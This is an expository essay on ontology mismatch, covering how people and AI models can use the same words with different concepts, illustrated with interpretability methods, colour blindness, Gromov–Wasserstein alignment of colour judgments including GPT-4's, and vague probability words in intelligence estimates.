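# Same Words, Different Concepts: Ontology Mismatch Between Agents and the Explanation of AI Models to People

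## What it means for two speakers' concepts to differ

Two agents have an ontology mismatch when their concepts do not correspond, even if they use the same words. The agents may be two people, or a person and an AI model. For example, two English speakers may both apply the word "penguin" to every penguin in the zoo and to nothing else. But if asked whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale, one may think of feathers and eggs while the other thinks of swimming in cold water. They could talk about penguins for years without noticing this difference.

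In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people which of two words was more similar to a target word. Half the people judged animals and half judged US politicians. Each person compared one target with 36 pairs and saw every pair twice. People gave the same answer both times on 88% of the pairs, but two people picked at random agreed only about half the time. Random answers would also produce agreement about half the time, but the 88% consistency shows that people held settled views, which differed from person to person. On every trial, people also guessed how many others out of 100 would share their answer. They mostly guessed about two-thirds, even for answers that almost nobody else gave. Judgments of similarity depend on the respect in which one compares, so some of this variation may come from which comparison came to mind.

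### Concepts as divisions of cases

Here, an agent's ontology is the set of concepts it uses to divide up the world, not the philosophical study of what exists. A concept is a way of grouping cases that the agent treats as alike for some purpose. A distinction is a difference between cases that the agent can detect and respond to. Most people have the distinction between two shades of navy blue, because they can see the difference when the shades are side by side, even though they treat both as navy when pairing socks. But an agent cannot sort cases by a difference it cannot detect.

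Suppose a concept gives each possible case *x* a label, *c*(*x*), and two cases *x* and *y* belong to the same group when *c*(*x*) = *c*(*y*). Every case then falls into exactly one group. Mathematicians call this division a partition and its groups equivalence classes. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) also uses the term "equivalence class" for what a concept can be. We can compare two agents' concepts by checking which cases one agent's partition groups together and the other's separates.

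Real concepts have less definite boundaries than this. The psychologist James Hampton (2020, in *Shifting Concepts*) points out that no higher authority can decide whether an avocado is a fruit or trampolining a sport, and that people change their minds about such cases from one week to the next. Some members are also more typical than others, as robins are more typical birds than penguins. One can allow for this by letting *c*(*x*) be a degree of membership between 0 and 1. The comparisons below still work when boundaries are blurred in this way.

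### Four kinds of mismatch

One agent may draw finer distinctions than the other. The English word "chair" covers both *chaise* and *fauteuil* in French, roughly a plain chair and an armchair. Translating either French word as "chair" loses some detail, but a French hearer can't tell from "chair" alone which of the two to picture.

Two speakers' boundaries for a word can also cross, so that neither division is a finer version of the other. A botanist's "fruit" includes the tomato and excludes rhubarb, while a cook's does the opposite, though they agree about apples. Translating between the two therefore loses information in both directions. Marti and colleagues recount that the US Supreme Court once had to choose between two such divisions and ruled that a tomato was a vegetable for tax purposes, because the law should follow the ordinary meaning of words. Boundaries between words for household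 objects can vary in the same way. *Avoiding Conflict* (Kabbach and Herbelot, 2021) cites the linguist William Labov's experiments, in which people drew the lines between "mug", "cup", "bowl" and "vase" differently as he varied an object's width, depth, contents or handle.

In other cases, people group things the same way but base the grouping on different features. Two people may give the same list of sports, one because the activities take physical effort and the other because they take skill. They might still disagree about darts, which takes skill but little effort. Hampton and his colleague Alessia Passanisi tested for this kind of difference by asking students to rate how typical various examples were of six categories, and how important various features were to each category. Students who agreed about the examples were no more likely than others to agree about the features, yet each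 student's answers were fairly stable when they repeated the test a week or two later. However, a later study that Hampton also describes found that the properties a person listed for a category predicted that person's own sorting better than other people's. The features a person considers important are therefore related to how that person groups things, but agreement between people about examples is poor evidence that they agree about which features matter.

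Finally, one agent may lack the concept entirely. A chess player who sees a knight attacking a king and a queen at once recognises a fork. A visitor who does not play sees the same pieces on the same squares but has no concept that groups forks together and separates them from other positions. This differs from colour blindness, where the person cannot see the distinction. Formally, lacking a concept is an extreme case of dividing less finely, with "everything" as the coarse group. The gap is much wider in practice, because "a chair with arms" explains *fauteuil* to anyone who knows chairs, whereas the visitor would first have to learn how a knight moves and why losing a queen matters.

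Ignorance of a word is a smaller problem than any of these. Someone who has won games for years by attacking two pieces at once, and has never heard the term "fork", has the concept and needs only the label. Shaw and Gaines, in *Comparing Conceptual Structures*, separated the two problems when they worked on expert systems, programs that store specialists' knowledge. They needed to compare what several experts meant, and sorted the possibilities by whether the terms matched and whether the distinctions did:

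| | Same distinction | Different distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| Same term | Consensus | Conflict |
| Different terms | Correspondence | Contrast |

Most unnoticed mismatches are in the cell marked "conflict", because a familiar word doesn't prompt a question the way an unfamiliar one does.

A difference in concepts is also distinct from a disagreement about facts. A fair way to tell them apart is to give both people the same full information about the case and see whether they still disagree. Looking up where penguins live will settle whether they live in the Arctic, but watching trampolining together all afternoon may not settle whether it is a sport. Some philosophers go further and accept what Hampton calls the publicity constraint, which holds that people cannot resolve a factual argument that depends on a concept unless they share the identical concept, because otherwise they are talking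 at cross-purposes. That seems too strong, given how much people settle despite the variation described above. The full-information test is also imperfect, because learning a fact can change a concept. A child who learns that whales suckle their young may redraw the boundary of "fish" at the same moment.

### Equal play with different concepts

A pair of imaginary programs shows how far two agents can get without shared concepts. Susan can add whole numbers. In her game the players take turns to claim a number from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that sum to 15 wins. Greg recognises patterns in grids, and his game is tic-tac-toe. The two can play each other if they have nine words, *a* to *i*, each of which means a number to Susan and a square to Greg:

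| Left column | Middle column | Right column |
|---|---|---|
| *f* = 2 | *d* = 7 | *h* = 6 |
| *e* = 9 | *c* = 5 | *a* = 1 |
| *g* = 4 | *b* = 3 | *i* = 8 |

The grid's eight rows, columns and diagonals each sum to 15, and no other set of three different numbers from 1 to 9 does, so a win in one game is always a win in the other. Suppose the moves run *f*, *i*, *h*, *d*, *g*, *c*, *e*. Susan sees that the first player now holds 2, 4 and 9, while Greg sees a completed left column. They agree that the game is over, as they would in every other game they could play.

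The difference between Susan's and Greg's concepts shows when the rules change. If the target becomes 16, Susan only has to change one number, but none of the new winning triples is a line on Greg's grid. If diagonals stop counting, Greg adapts easily, while Susan has to memorise which two sums no longer win.

Suppose Susan tries to teach Greg the word "even" by example. The even words are *f*, *h*, *g* and *i*, which are the four corners of Greg's grid. Greg could learn "even" as "corner" and answer correctly for all nine words. He and Susan would sort the words into the same groups using different features, and no question within the game would expose the difference. That would take a new case, such as the number 10 or a larger board. Kabbach and Herbelot make a similar argument about people, based on computer models of word meaning. They argue that speakers may coordinate without holding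 the same concepts, as long as the differences do not conflict.

### How a network comes to have concepts nobody gave it

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers. Training repeatedly runs the calculation on examples, measures the error in the output, and adjusts each number slightly to reduce that error. The designers choose the task and the measure of error, but not the intermediate quantities that the calculation passes through. Quantities that help lower the error tend to persist, and some of them amount to groupings of the inputs. These groupings need not match any that people use.

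Two speakers' concepts sometimes match. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read from AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing itself, without using human games.

Two networks trained on one task can also end up like Susan and Greg. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add numbers with wrap-around, as on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. Their clock had 59 hours. Both of the networks they examined most closely placed the numbers around circles. One then added the two angles, much as a person reading a clock does. The other averaged the two points and got its answer from the slice of the disc in which the midpoint fell, hence "pizza". If *a* and *b* are the inputs and *w* sets the spacing of numbers around the circle, the clock method gives each candidate answer *c* the score

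cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

and the pizza method multiplies this by |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|. The extra factor shrinks towards zero when the two inputs sit on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint then lies near the centre, where all the slices meet. The averaging network made up for this by using several circles at once: with one circle left in place it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three 91.4%. When Zhong and colleagues isolated its circles one at a time, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for about 75%.

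These may not really be two ways of thinking. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two implementations of one strategy. On their account, each unit in the network responds to a family of nearby answers, where "nearby" means a few steps apart when going round the circle at a certain stride. Units with different strides respond to different families, and only the correct answer gets strong support from all of them. The difference between Susan and Greg also disappears if each is described as a player of an abstract game with nine moves and eight winning triples. A claim that two agents' concepts differ therefore needs to specify a level of description. The level that matters in practice is usually the one that predicts what the agents will do with a case neither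 has met.

### Reading concepts from a network's numbers

A network processes an input in stages called layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers called activations. If the list has 500 numbers, each input corresponds to a point in a 500-dimensional space. Interpretability, the study of what networks represent, is largely the study of how these points are arranged.

A feature is a pattern in a network's activations that researchers treat as one unit of what the network represents. It may be a single activation, such as the "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI described in a language model in 2017, which tracked fairly well how positive or negative a text was. More often the pattern spreads over many activations, and researchers usually treat the feature as a direction in the space of activations.

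A concept vector is a direction in a network's activation space that stands for one concept. AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) describes one way to find it, from a talk by Been Kim, a researcher who works on explaining AI models. People collect pictures of striped things and run them through an image network, then use the activations to find a direction that means "striped" to a person. They can then test whether the network's "zebra" classification is sensitive to movement along that direction. The amount of a concept present in an input is the dot product *v* · *z* of the concept vector *v* and the input's activations *z*, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The method assumes that concepts lie along straight lines. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in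 AlphaZero*, call this a strong assumption but say a surprising amount of evidence supports it. They accept that they may miss concepts stored in some other way.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen concept from the activations. They label some inputs, say as true or false statements, and fit a formula that recovers the labels from *z*. In the simplest version, the formula is a direction plus a threshold. If the probe succeeds, the information is present and easy to extract, but the network may not use it or group cases the way the labels do. Because people supply the labels, a probe can only find concepts they have thought to look for.

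Sparse autoencoders avoid the labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation list as a combination of a few features drawn from a large learned set:

*z* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ.

Each *d* is a direction that stays fixed after training, and each *f* is the strength of that feature in a given input. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many strengths above zero, so only a handful of the thousands or millions of available features are active for any one input. The features have no names, so someone looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and writes a description. Because that description uses human words, the concept it expresses may not match the feature.

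### Machine concepts and human concepts

Kim's 2022 talk showed two overlapping circles, one for what machines represent and one for what humans represent. Schut and colleagues call the machine's set M and the human's set H. The overlap, M ∩ H, contains what both have, while H − M contains what only people have and M − H what only machines have. The standard example of M − H is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Commentators found the move very strange, and it turned the game. Kim's stated goal was to enlarge the overlap. Schut and colleagues complain that interpretability research has mostly tried to "shoehorn" M into the overlap.

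Hewitt and colleagues, Kim among them, expect that even when a machine and a human seem to share a concept, careful inspection will show that their versions differ. Their example is the sentiment neuron. "Sentiment" seems a reasonable label for it, but the neuron probably departs from what people mean by sentiment in systematic ways that nobody has yet worked out, and the familiar word makes people less likely to look for them. They go on to argue for new words. Their claim is more a prediction than a result, but a finding about earlier image networks supports it. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Been Kim*, a team at the University of Tübingen found that such networks relied more on texture, such as an elephant's skin, than on an elephant's outline. Such a network could agree with a person on every ordinary photograph of an elephant, yet mistake a grey, wrinkled sofa for one.

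The circles make this easy to overlook, because a thing is either in a set or out of it. They represent a missing concept well, but they have no good place for a concept that divides more finely than its counterpart, crosses its boundary, or picks out the same cases by other features. Such concepts tend to end up in the overlap because they share a name. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023), which treats human and machine as two observers of the same inputs, holds that communication requires concepts with the same name to have the same or similar enough meaning. It also notes that the human's concepts depend on who the human is and what they are trying to do, so there is no single H. A grandmaster's H contains forks and a beginner's does not, so the same machine concept can fall inside the overlap for the grandmaster and outside it for the beginner.

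## Colour words and eyes that draw different distinctions

Colour vision gives an unusually clear case of ontology mismatch, because physiologists can trace it to particular cells in the eye. A person with red-green colour blindness calls tomatoes red, but may have to look for ripe ones among leaves by their shape, while most people can pick them out at a glance.

### From a spectrum to three numbers

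A light's spectrum is the amount of energy it carries at each wavelength. Writing it down takes a long list of numbers, one for each narrow band between about 400 nanometres (violet) and 700 (deep red). The eye reduces this list to three numbers. Daylight vision uses three kinds of light-sensitive cell, the L, M and S cones, which are most sensitive to long, medium and short wavelengths. Their ranges overlap, and each kind's response is a weighted sum over the whole spectrum. For the L cones it is

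*L* = *e*₁*s*₁ + *e*₂*s*₂ + … + *e*ₙ*s*ₙ,

where each *e* is the light's energy in one band and each *s* is the L cones' sensitivity to that band. The M and S responses are the same sum with different sensitivities.

A cone loses information about wavelength when it adds up the light it absorbs. A response of 50 could come from a dim light at a wavelength the cone absorbs well, or from a bright light at one it absorbs badly. Only a comparison between kinds of cone can distinguish the two. Lights with different spectra therefore look identical if all three sums are the same, and colour scientists call such lights metamers. Screens rely on metamers to reproduce colours. A phone showing a photograph of a lemon emits mostly red and green light, with a spectrum unlike the lemon's, but produces the same three cone responses. Colour vision therefore partitions lights into groups of metamers, which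 a viewer cannot tell apart however carefully they look.

A dichromat has only two working kinds of cone. Suppose two lights produce the (L, M, S) responses (50, 30, 10) and (50, 45, 10), in made-up units. The second light looks greener to a trichromat, who has all three kinds. Someone without M cones gets (50, 10) from both, so the lights look the same. Red-green dichromats lack either M cones (deuteranopes) or L cones (protanopes). The closely related L and M pigments differ by three amino acids, according to research from the Nagoya Institute of Technology reported in *Color Blind?* (Irving, 2026).

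A dichromat's partition is coarser than a trichromat's. People with anomalous trichromacy, a milder form of colour blindness, have three kinds of cone, but one has an unusual sensitivity. They accept some colour matches that most people reject and reject some that most people accept, so their partition is neither coarser nor finer than the usual one.

### Naming colours without seeing the difference

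Most red-green dichromats use "red" and "green" fairly well. They learn the colour names of familiar things such as sky, grass and oranges, sometimes without realising that they have a deficiency, according to *Orthogonal Relations and Color Constancy in Dichromatic Colorblindness*. Brightness and context give them more clues. Long wavelengths look dim to a protanope, so a surprisingly dark jumper is probably red. The stop signal is at the top of the traffic light, and a strawberry on sale is probably ripe. Dichromats can also learn from conversation how colour words relate to each other, for example that pink is a pale red.

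The psychologists Dorothea Jameson and Leo Hurvich studied this in a 1978 paper subtitled *"Reds" and "Greens" Don't Look Alike but Their Colors Do*. They had dichromats arrange a standard set of coloured caps by similarity and name them. The arrangements showed the usual confusions, but the names were much closer to ordinary usage. Jameson and Hurvich pointed to lightness as a cue. A dichromat can learn that the darker of two otherwise similar caps is usually the one other people call red.

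This is much like Greg's learning "even" as "corner". The dichromat applies the same two words as everyone else to mostly the same things, but uses different features to do so. Dichromats therefore keep both words, even though their eyes distinguish fewer groups of colours, and draw the line between the words in a different place.

The differences appear when the usual cues are missing or misleading. In *Variability and systematic differences in normal, protan, and deutan color naming*, people named single-wavelength lights, which were not tied to any familiar object. Among those with L-cone deficiencies, 65% called some lights in the orange or red range "green", as did 51% of those with M-cone deficiencies. The researchers suspected that brightness was misleading them, since lights set to be equally bright for normal vision are not equally bright for colour-blind people. A participant who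 relied on brightness could therefore make consistent errors.

People with red-green colour deficiency also name some pale and greyish colours differently from people with normal vision. In *Perception of color emotions for single colors in red-green defective observers*, most people with normal vision called a set of cyans blue, but more than half of the red-green deficient participants called all but the darkest ones green. About 15% called them grey or white, all of them protanopes. That makes sense because, for every red-green dichromat, some blue-green produces the same balance of responses in the two remaining cone types as white light does.

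People who know about their deficiency can be good judges of it. Moreira, Lillo and Álvaro (2021), in *“Red-Green” or “Brown-Green” Dichromats?*, asked 17 dichromats to pick out, from 102 colours, all those that each basic colour word could describe. They also asked 31 dichromats, without showing any colours, which colour words they found hard to tell apart. The two sets of answers agreed closely. They think "brown-green" would be a better name for the condition than "red-green".

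### Dalton's geranium

John Dalton, the English chemist who later proposed the atomic theory, was about 26 when he discovered that his colour vision was unusual. He described it to a Manchester learned society in 1794, and the account was published in 1798. Before this discovery, he had thought that other people named some colours badly. He accepted "pink" as a description of a pink flower but thought "red" was quite wrong, because pink looked to him close to blue and almost unrelated to red. He sometimes asked people in earnest whether a flower was blue or pink, and they usually thought he was joking.

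He made the discovery in the autumn of 1792, when he looked at a pink geranium by candlelight. By day it had looked sky-blue to him, but now he saw no blue in it, only what he called red. He asked his friends whether they saw the change, and only his brother did.

The flower reflects both long and short wavelengths. Daylight contains plenty of both, but a candle gives off very little short-wavelength light. Suppose the flower's (L, S) cone responses were (40, 60) by day and (60, 10) by candlelight. Dalton's eyes could compare only these two responses, so he saw the flower's colour move from one side of his range to the other. His friends' eyes also compared L with M, so the flower still looked pink to them.

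Dalton guessed that the fluid inside his eyes was tinted blue and left instructions for someone to check after his death. The fluid was clear. In 1995, David Hunt and colleagues extracted DNA from a preserved piece of one eye and found that Dalton had been a deuteranope.

It is harder to say what the geranium looked like to him. *Colour blindness* quotes the psychologist Stephen Palmer for the usual view, that dichromats see the world in blues, yellows and greys. The most direct evidence comes from the few people who are colour-blind in only one eye, since they can compare the two. *Red-Green Blindness Confined to One Eye* describes a case in which the colours seen with the dichromatic eye ranged from orange to greenish blue, which doesn't quite match the usual view. In such cases, though, it is often uncertain whether the good eye is fully normal or the other fully dichromatic. The philosophers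 Byrne and Hilbert (2010), in *How Do Things Look to the Color-Blind?*, treat the matter as a question about which colours a dichromat's experience represents. Matching tests alone can't answer that question, because they establish only which lights a dichromat confuses.

### People with a fourth kind of cone

Some people may see differences that ordinary trichromats cannot. The genes for the L and M pigments lie on the X chromosome, and women usually have two copies of it. A woman can therefore inherit two versions of one pigment, which gives her four kinds of cone. Suppose two lights both produce L, M and S responses of (50, 30, 10), but the fourth kind of cone responds with strength 42 to one light and 36 to the other. If her brain can use the extra signal, she sees two colours. To ordinary trichromats the lights look the same, as red and green do to a deuteranope.

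Having a fourth kind of cone does not seem to be enough to give someone a fourth dimension of colour. In *The Dimensionality of Color Vision in Carriers of Anomalous Trichromacy*, Gabriele Jordan and colleagues (2010) tested women who carry a gene for a mild colour deficiency and so might have four kinds of cone. Of 24 carriers of the M-cone form, only one behaved on every test as if she had a fourth dimension of colour, and the pigments in her cones were unusually well separated. Jameson and Highnote, in *Richer color experience in observers with multiple photopigment opsin genes*, also link extra pigment genes to richer colour experience.

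Unlike Dalton, who grew up with words for a difference he could not see, a woman like this can see a difference that has no common name, because most people cannot see it. She could invent a word for it, but would have trouble teaching it to most of her friends.

### Swapped experiences

Two people might also experience colours differently yet distinguish all the same ones. Philosophers call this the inverted spectrum, and a version of it goes back to John Locke. *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, by the philosopher Keith Allen, describes a case in which a tomato looks to one person the way fresh grass looks to another, and vice versa. Both learned "red" from tomatoes and "green" from grass, so they agree about what to call everything.

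Let *d*₁(*x*, *y*) be how different colours *x* and *y* look to the first person, and *d*₂(*x*, *y*) how different they look to the second. In the thought experiment, *d*₁ and *d*₂ are equal for every pair. Both people agree that pink is closer to red than to yellow, and can tell a lime from a lemon. They give the same answers to any question about names, matches or similarities, so we can't detect the swap from what they say.

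With colour blindness, however, *d*₁ is large and *d*₂ is zero for some pairs. If a trichromat and a deuteranope are asked whether the lights (50, 30, 10) and (50, 45, 10) match, the trichromat will say no and the deuteranope yes. Words can reveal this difference, but only if the two people discuss a suitable pair, and Dalton went 26 years without finding a convincing one.

A perfect swap may not be possible with real human colours, because they are not arranged symmetrically. The most vivid yellow is lighter than the most vivid blue. Orange turns brown when darkened enough, and most people regard brown as a different colour, while dark blue is still blue. If someone's experiences of yellow and blue were swapped, we would expect them to describe vivid lemons as darker than vivid cornflowers. A defender of the thought experiment can reply that only hue is swapped, not lightness. But then hue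 must be symmetrical enough for the swap to go unnoticed, which is testable.

### Matching colours without using their names

Suppose a woman rates how different three colours look, from 0 for very similar to 7 for very different. She gives red and orange a 2, orange and blue a 6, and red and blue a 7. A man rates the same three colours, but we hide their names and call them *x*, *y* and *z*. He gives *y* and *z* a 2, *x* and *y* a 6, and *x* and *z* a 7. The two sets of ratings agree only if *x* is blue, *y* is orange and *z* is red.

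If both of them had rated red and orange as equally far from blue, red and orange could be swapped without changing any rating, and we could not tell which was which. The inverted spectrum requires this kind of swap.

Gromov–Wasserstein alignment applies the same idea to longer lists. Let *D*ᵢⱼ be the difference between colours *i* and *j* in one set of judgments, and *D*′ₖₗ the difference between colours *k* and *l* in the other. The method looks for a table of weights *Γ*, in which *Γ*ᵢₖ is the weight on matching colour *i* with colour *k*, that makes

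Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D*′ₖₗ)² *Γ*ᵢₖ *Γ*ⱼₗ

as small as possible, adding up over all *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*. If *i* goes with *k* and *j* goes with *l*, then the distance from *i* to *j* should be about the same as the distance from *k* to *l*. The sum grows whenever it isn't.

For 93 colours there are about 10¹⁴⁴ possible one-to-one matchings, far too many to try. The search instead starts from a random *Γ* and improves it step by step. An extra term in the formula favours spread-out weights, which makes the search easier. It can still get stuck on a poor answer, so Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, ran it 500 times and kept the result with the smallest sum. They used the colour labels only afterwards, to count how many colours the method had matched with themselves.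 Guessing would get about one in 93 right, or 1.08%.

Their data came from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness (the "colour-atypical" group). Each person rated some of the pairs, and Kawakita and colleagues averaged the ratings within each group. They compared the typical group's ratings with the atypical group's and with distances in two standard colour systems, RGB and LAB. RGB describes a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue, while LAB is designed to have distances that reflect how different colours look to people. They also had two OpenAI language models rate every pair.

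| Compared with colour-typical people | Correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB distances | 0.71 | 4.30% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB distances | 0.60 | 5.38% |
| Colour-atypical people | 0.57 | 7.53% |

The correlation between the two groups of people is fairly high because most colour pairs do not depend much on telling red from green. Navy and cream, for example, look very different to both groups. But the correlation uses labels to match navy with navy, while alignment uses only the pattern of distances between colours. In the atypical group's pattern, reds and greens lie close together, and Kawakita and colleagues think this local difference is probably enough to disrupt the whole matching.

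Small differences between two patterns can sharply lower the matching rate, so a match of 7 out of 93 colours does not show that the groups have only those 7 in common. LAB, a serious attempt to model typical colour vision, scored even lower. In simulations for a later study, the same researchers made pairs of patterns that all correlated at about 0.7, and the matching rates ranged from nearly perfect down to chance. A high matching rate is therefore strong evidence that two patterns agree in detail, but a low one is weak evidence of how far apart they are.

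### Whether your red is my red

The later study, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my “red” your “red”?*, supplied a comparison that the first had lacked, between two groups of people with the same kind of colour vision. The researchers drew two separate groups of 128 people at random, aligned their judgments, and repeated this 20 times for each kind of comparison. These are the average results:

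| Groups compared | Best match correct | Correct colour among the best five |
|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 94% |
| Atypical with atypical | 57% | 95% |
| Typical with atypical | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 5.4% |

The colour-blind groups agreed with each other at least as well as the typical groups did, even though the severity of the deficiency varies from person to person. Their judgments therefore follow a consistent pattern of their own and aren't just a noisy version of typical ones.

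These results also count against the simplest version of the inverted spectrum, in which you have the same colour experiences as I do but in response to different objects. If typical colour judgments had a strong symmetry, say between reds and greens, the method would have been as likely to produce the swapped matching as the right one. It usually put each colour in about the right place, so the pattern of similarities seems asymmetric enough to identify most colours roughly by their relations alone. Swapping the experiences should therefore change some of the similarities. The results don't rule out that you have an entirely different set of experiences with the same pattern of relations.

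Allen takes the researchers' hypothesis to be that people whose experiences have the same structure have identical experiences, and he objects that two structures could match while every colour in them differed. In the 2025 paper, Kawakita and colleagues make the weaker claim that a matching structure is necessary but not sufficient for having the same experiences. They give language models as an example, since GPT-4's ratings align with people's but they do not conclude that it experiences colour. They also allow that similarity ratings may reflect what people know about colours as well as how colours look.

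Brain scans have the same limit. The neuroscientists Andreas Bartels and Michael Bannert recorded activity in the visual areas of 15 people's brains as they looked at reds, greens and yellows, then used patterns shared across the brains to predict which colour a person was seeing. In the Science News article *Your red is my red, at least to our brains*, Bartels says the findings can't show how it feels to see red.

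All the alignment results are about groups. No participant rated more than 162 of the 4,371 pairs, and Kawakita and colleagues estimate that aligning two individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings from each. The University of Tokyo team said in a press release that they could not yet draw conclusions about individual differences. Such differences probably exist, even among people with typical vision. In *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, Zimnicki and Rogers collected similarity judgments of 58 colours and built a separate map for each participant. The maps differed reliably, and a person's own map helped predict their judgments of new items.

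### Colour in AI models

GPT-4's 91.4% was a striking result for a 2023 model that never saw a colour in the main experiment. Kawakita and colleagues gave it pairs of hex codes, which are six-character codes for amounts of red, green and blue. It must have learned something about how colours look to people, from the text or images in its training data, because the distances between RGB values matched only 5.38% of colours. A version that looked at patches of colour did slightly worse. GPT-3.5 got only 11.8% exactly right, though it often chose a similar colour.

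GPT-4's 91.4% is well above the 51% for two groups of people, but this does not show that GPT-4 was more like people than people are like each other. The GPT-4 comparison used all 426 typical participants, while the other used groups of 128, whose averages are noisier. The researchers also processed the ratings differently in the two studies. GPT-4 and the participants shared a largely English-speaking background, which may have made their ratings more similar.

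Ratings are also only a model's answers, so they leave open how it represents colour internally. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) examines the activations of other language models and reports that their arrangement of colours resembles LAB most closely in the early to middle layers, then less closely towards the output. It suggests that this is because later layers help choose the next word, which depends little on how similar two colours look. Descriptions containing a basic colour word such as "red" produced a closer resemblance than indirect ones. However, LAB aligned badly with people's judgments, so a resemblance to it may be fairly coarse.

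Networks that process images can agree with people about colour categories but differ on how strongly a colour belongs to each one. Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, compared eleven such networks with a model of human colour naming based on a survey of 2,496 people. In that model, a colour can belong partly to several categories, as a brownish red does. All eleven networks grouped colours into the main categories about equally well, but they differed more in how well they reproduced the partial memberships. Two networks that had learned by filling in missing parts of pictures, without captions or labels, reached a correlation of 0.67 with the human pattern, and none of the others exceeded 0.58. After Igali and Shamoi removed what ordinary colour distance could explain, the best score was 0.47 among those two and 0.28 among the rest.

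Igali and Shamoi also describe a 2025 study that seems to have found the opposite. Wickramanayaka and Oizumi used Gromov–Wasserstein alignment on sixteen networks, and the one closest to people's similarity judgments was CLIP, which learns by matching pictures with captions. One study used people's judgments of how similar colours look and the other used the names people give them, so a network could do well on one and badly on the other. Igali and Shamoi add that their networks differed in size and training data as well as in method, so the method may not explain the difference.

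*Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap using a board game in which players connect words with squares on a board of 480 colours. The study collected answers from 325 people, excluded nine who reported a colour deficiency, and tested 162 CLIP-type models on the same 100 words. The models came close to people on foods and plants but did much worse on abstract and subjective words and on popular culture, where they often defaulted to blue. Some human answers would be hard to guess from the colours of real objects. The Spanish speakers, for example, mostly chose yellow for "tractor" because of a well-known song about a yellow one, although real tractors are more often red or green.

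Models that can discuss pictures also match people on some colour distinctions and differ on others. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025), GPT-4o rated how similar 360 photographs of rocks looked. Researchers used those ratings to order the rocks from dark to light, and the result correlated with people's ordering at about 0.93. The correlation for red versus green was lower, at about 0.80. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that these models name typical reds and greens much as people do but diverge on less typical shades. They may also give one shade different names depending on the object it appears on.

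## How a mismatch goes unnoticed and how conversation exposes it

Silent reinterpretation happens when a hearer replaces the speaker's concept with the nearest one of their own and neither of them notices. The hearer gets only the speaker's word, so they have to supply the concept themselves. Each person then acts on their own concept, and if their actions fit together, nothing reveals the difference. For example, a colour-blind person can say "red" for years without anyone objecting.

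A mismatch can go unnoticed even among people who choose their words carefully. In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the estimate, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a senior State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

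Each member thought the phrase fit the odds he had in mind, so they never discussed the odds themselves. The difference emerged only when someone asked for a number. Events could hardly have exposed it, because if the attack had come, the member who thought of 20% could have replied that unlikely things sometimes happen.

### Why ordinary cases hide the difference

Suppose two people label a fraction *p* of cases differently, and the cases they discuss come up at random. The chance that they get through *n* cases without a conflict is

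(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If two people differ on 4% of cases, the chance of no conflict in 20 cases is 0.96²⁰, or about 44%. If they differ on 30%, the chance is 0.7²⁰, or below 0.1%. People therefore tend to notice large differences early, while small ones can go unnoticed for longer. At 4%, they need 17 cases for an even chance of meeting a conflict and 74 for a 95% chance.

They also have to notice the conflict. If they notice only a fraction *q* of conflicts, the chance that they see no problem in *n* cases is (1 − *pq*)ⁿ. When *q* is a quarter, the pair who differ on 4% of cases have an 82% chance of noticing no conflict in 20 cases, and the pair who differ on 30% have a 21% chance. In Kent's example, *q* was close to zero because no single event could contradict anyone's odds.

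Computers make some of these differences more visible. A colleague who hears an unexpected word will usually guess what you meant, which hides the difference, but a program that doesn't recognise the word fails. Kabbach and Herbelot mention research from the 1990s on interfaces operated by command words, where people's agreement about which word to use for a function ranged from 0.07 to 0.18, with 1 being full agreement.

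The formula treats each case as a new random draw, but people in conversation return to the same familiar examples, and mentioning a dining chair again tests nothing new. People also agree most about familiar examples. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg had 30 students judge 540 item-category pairs, such as "apple" and "fruit". The students agreed about typical members, such as chairs as furniture, and about unrelated items, such as cucumbers as furniture, but disagreed about cases in between, such as bookends. They also often changed their answers about these cases between two sessions, so some of the disagreement came from indecision rather than from two settled concepts.

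### How many versions of a common word people hold

In the study of animals and politicians described earlier, Marti and colleagues also estimated how many versions of each concept people held. They sorted people into groups whose members gave similar answers. More groups always fit the answers better, so they added a group only if the improvement justified the extra complexity. They also allowed for people sometimes being inconsistent in their own answers.

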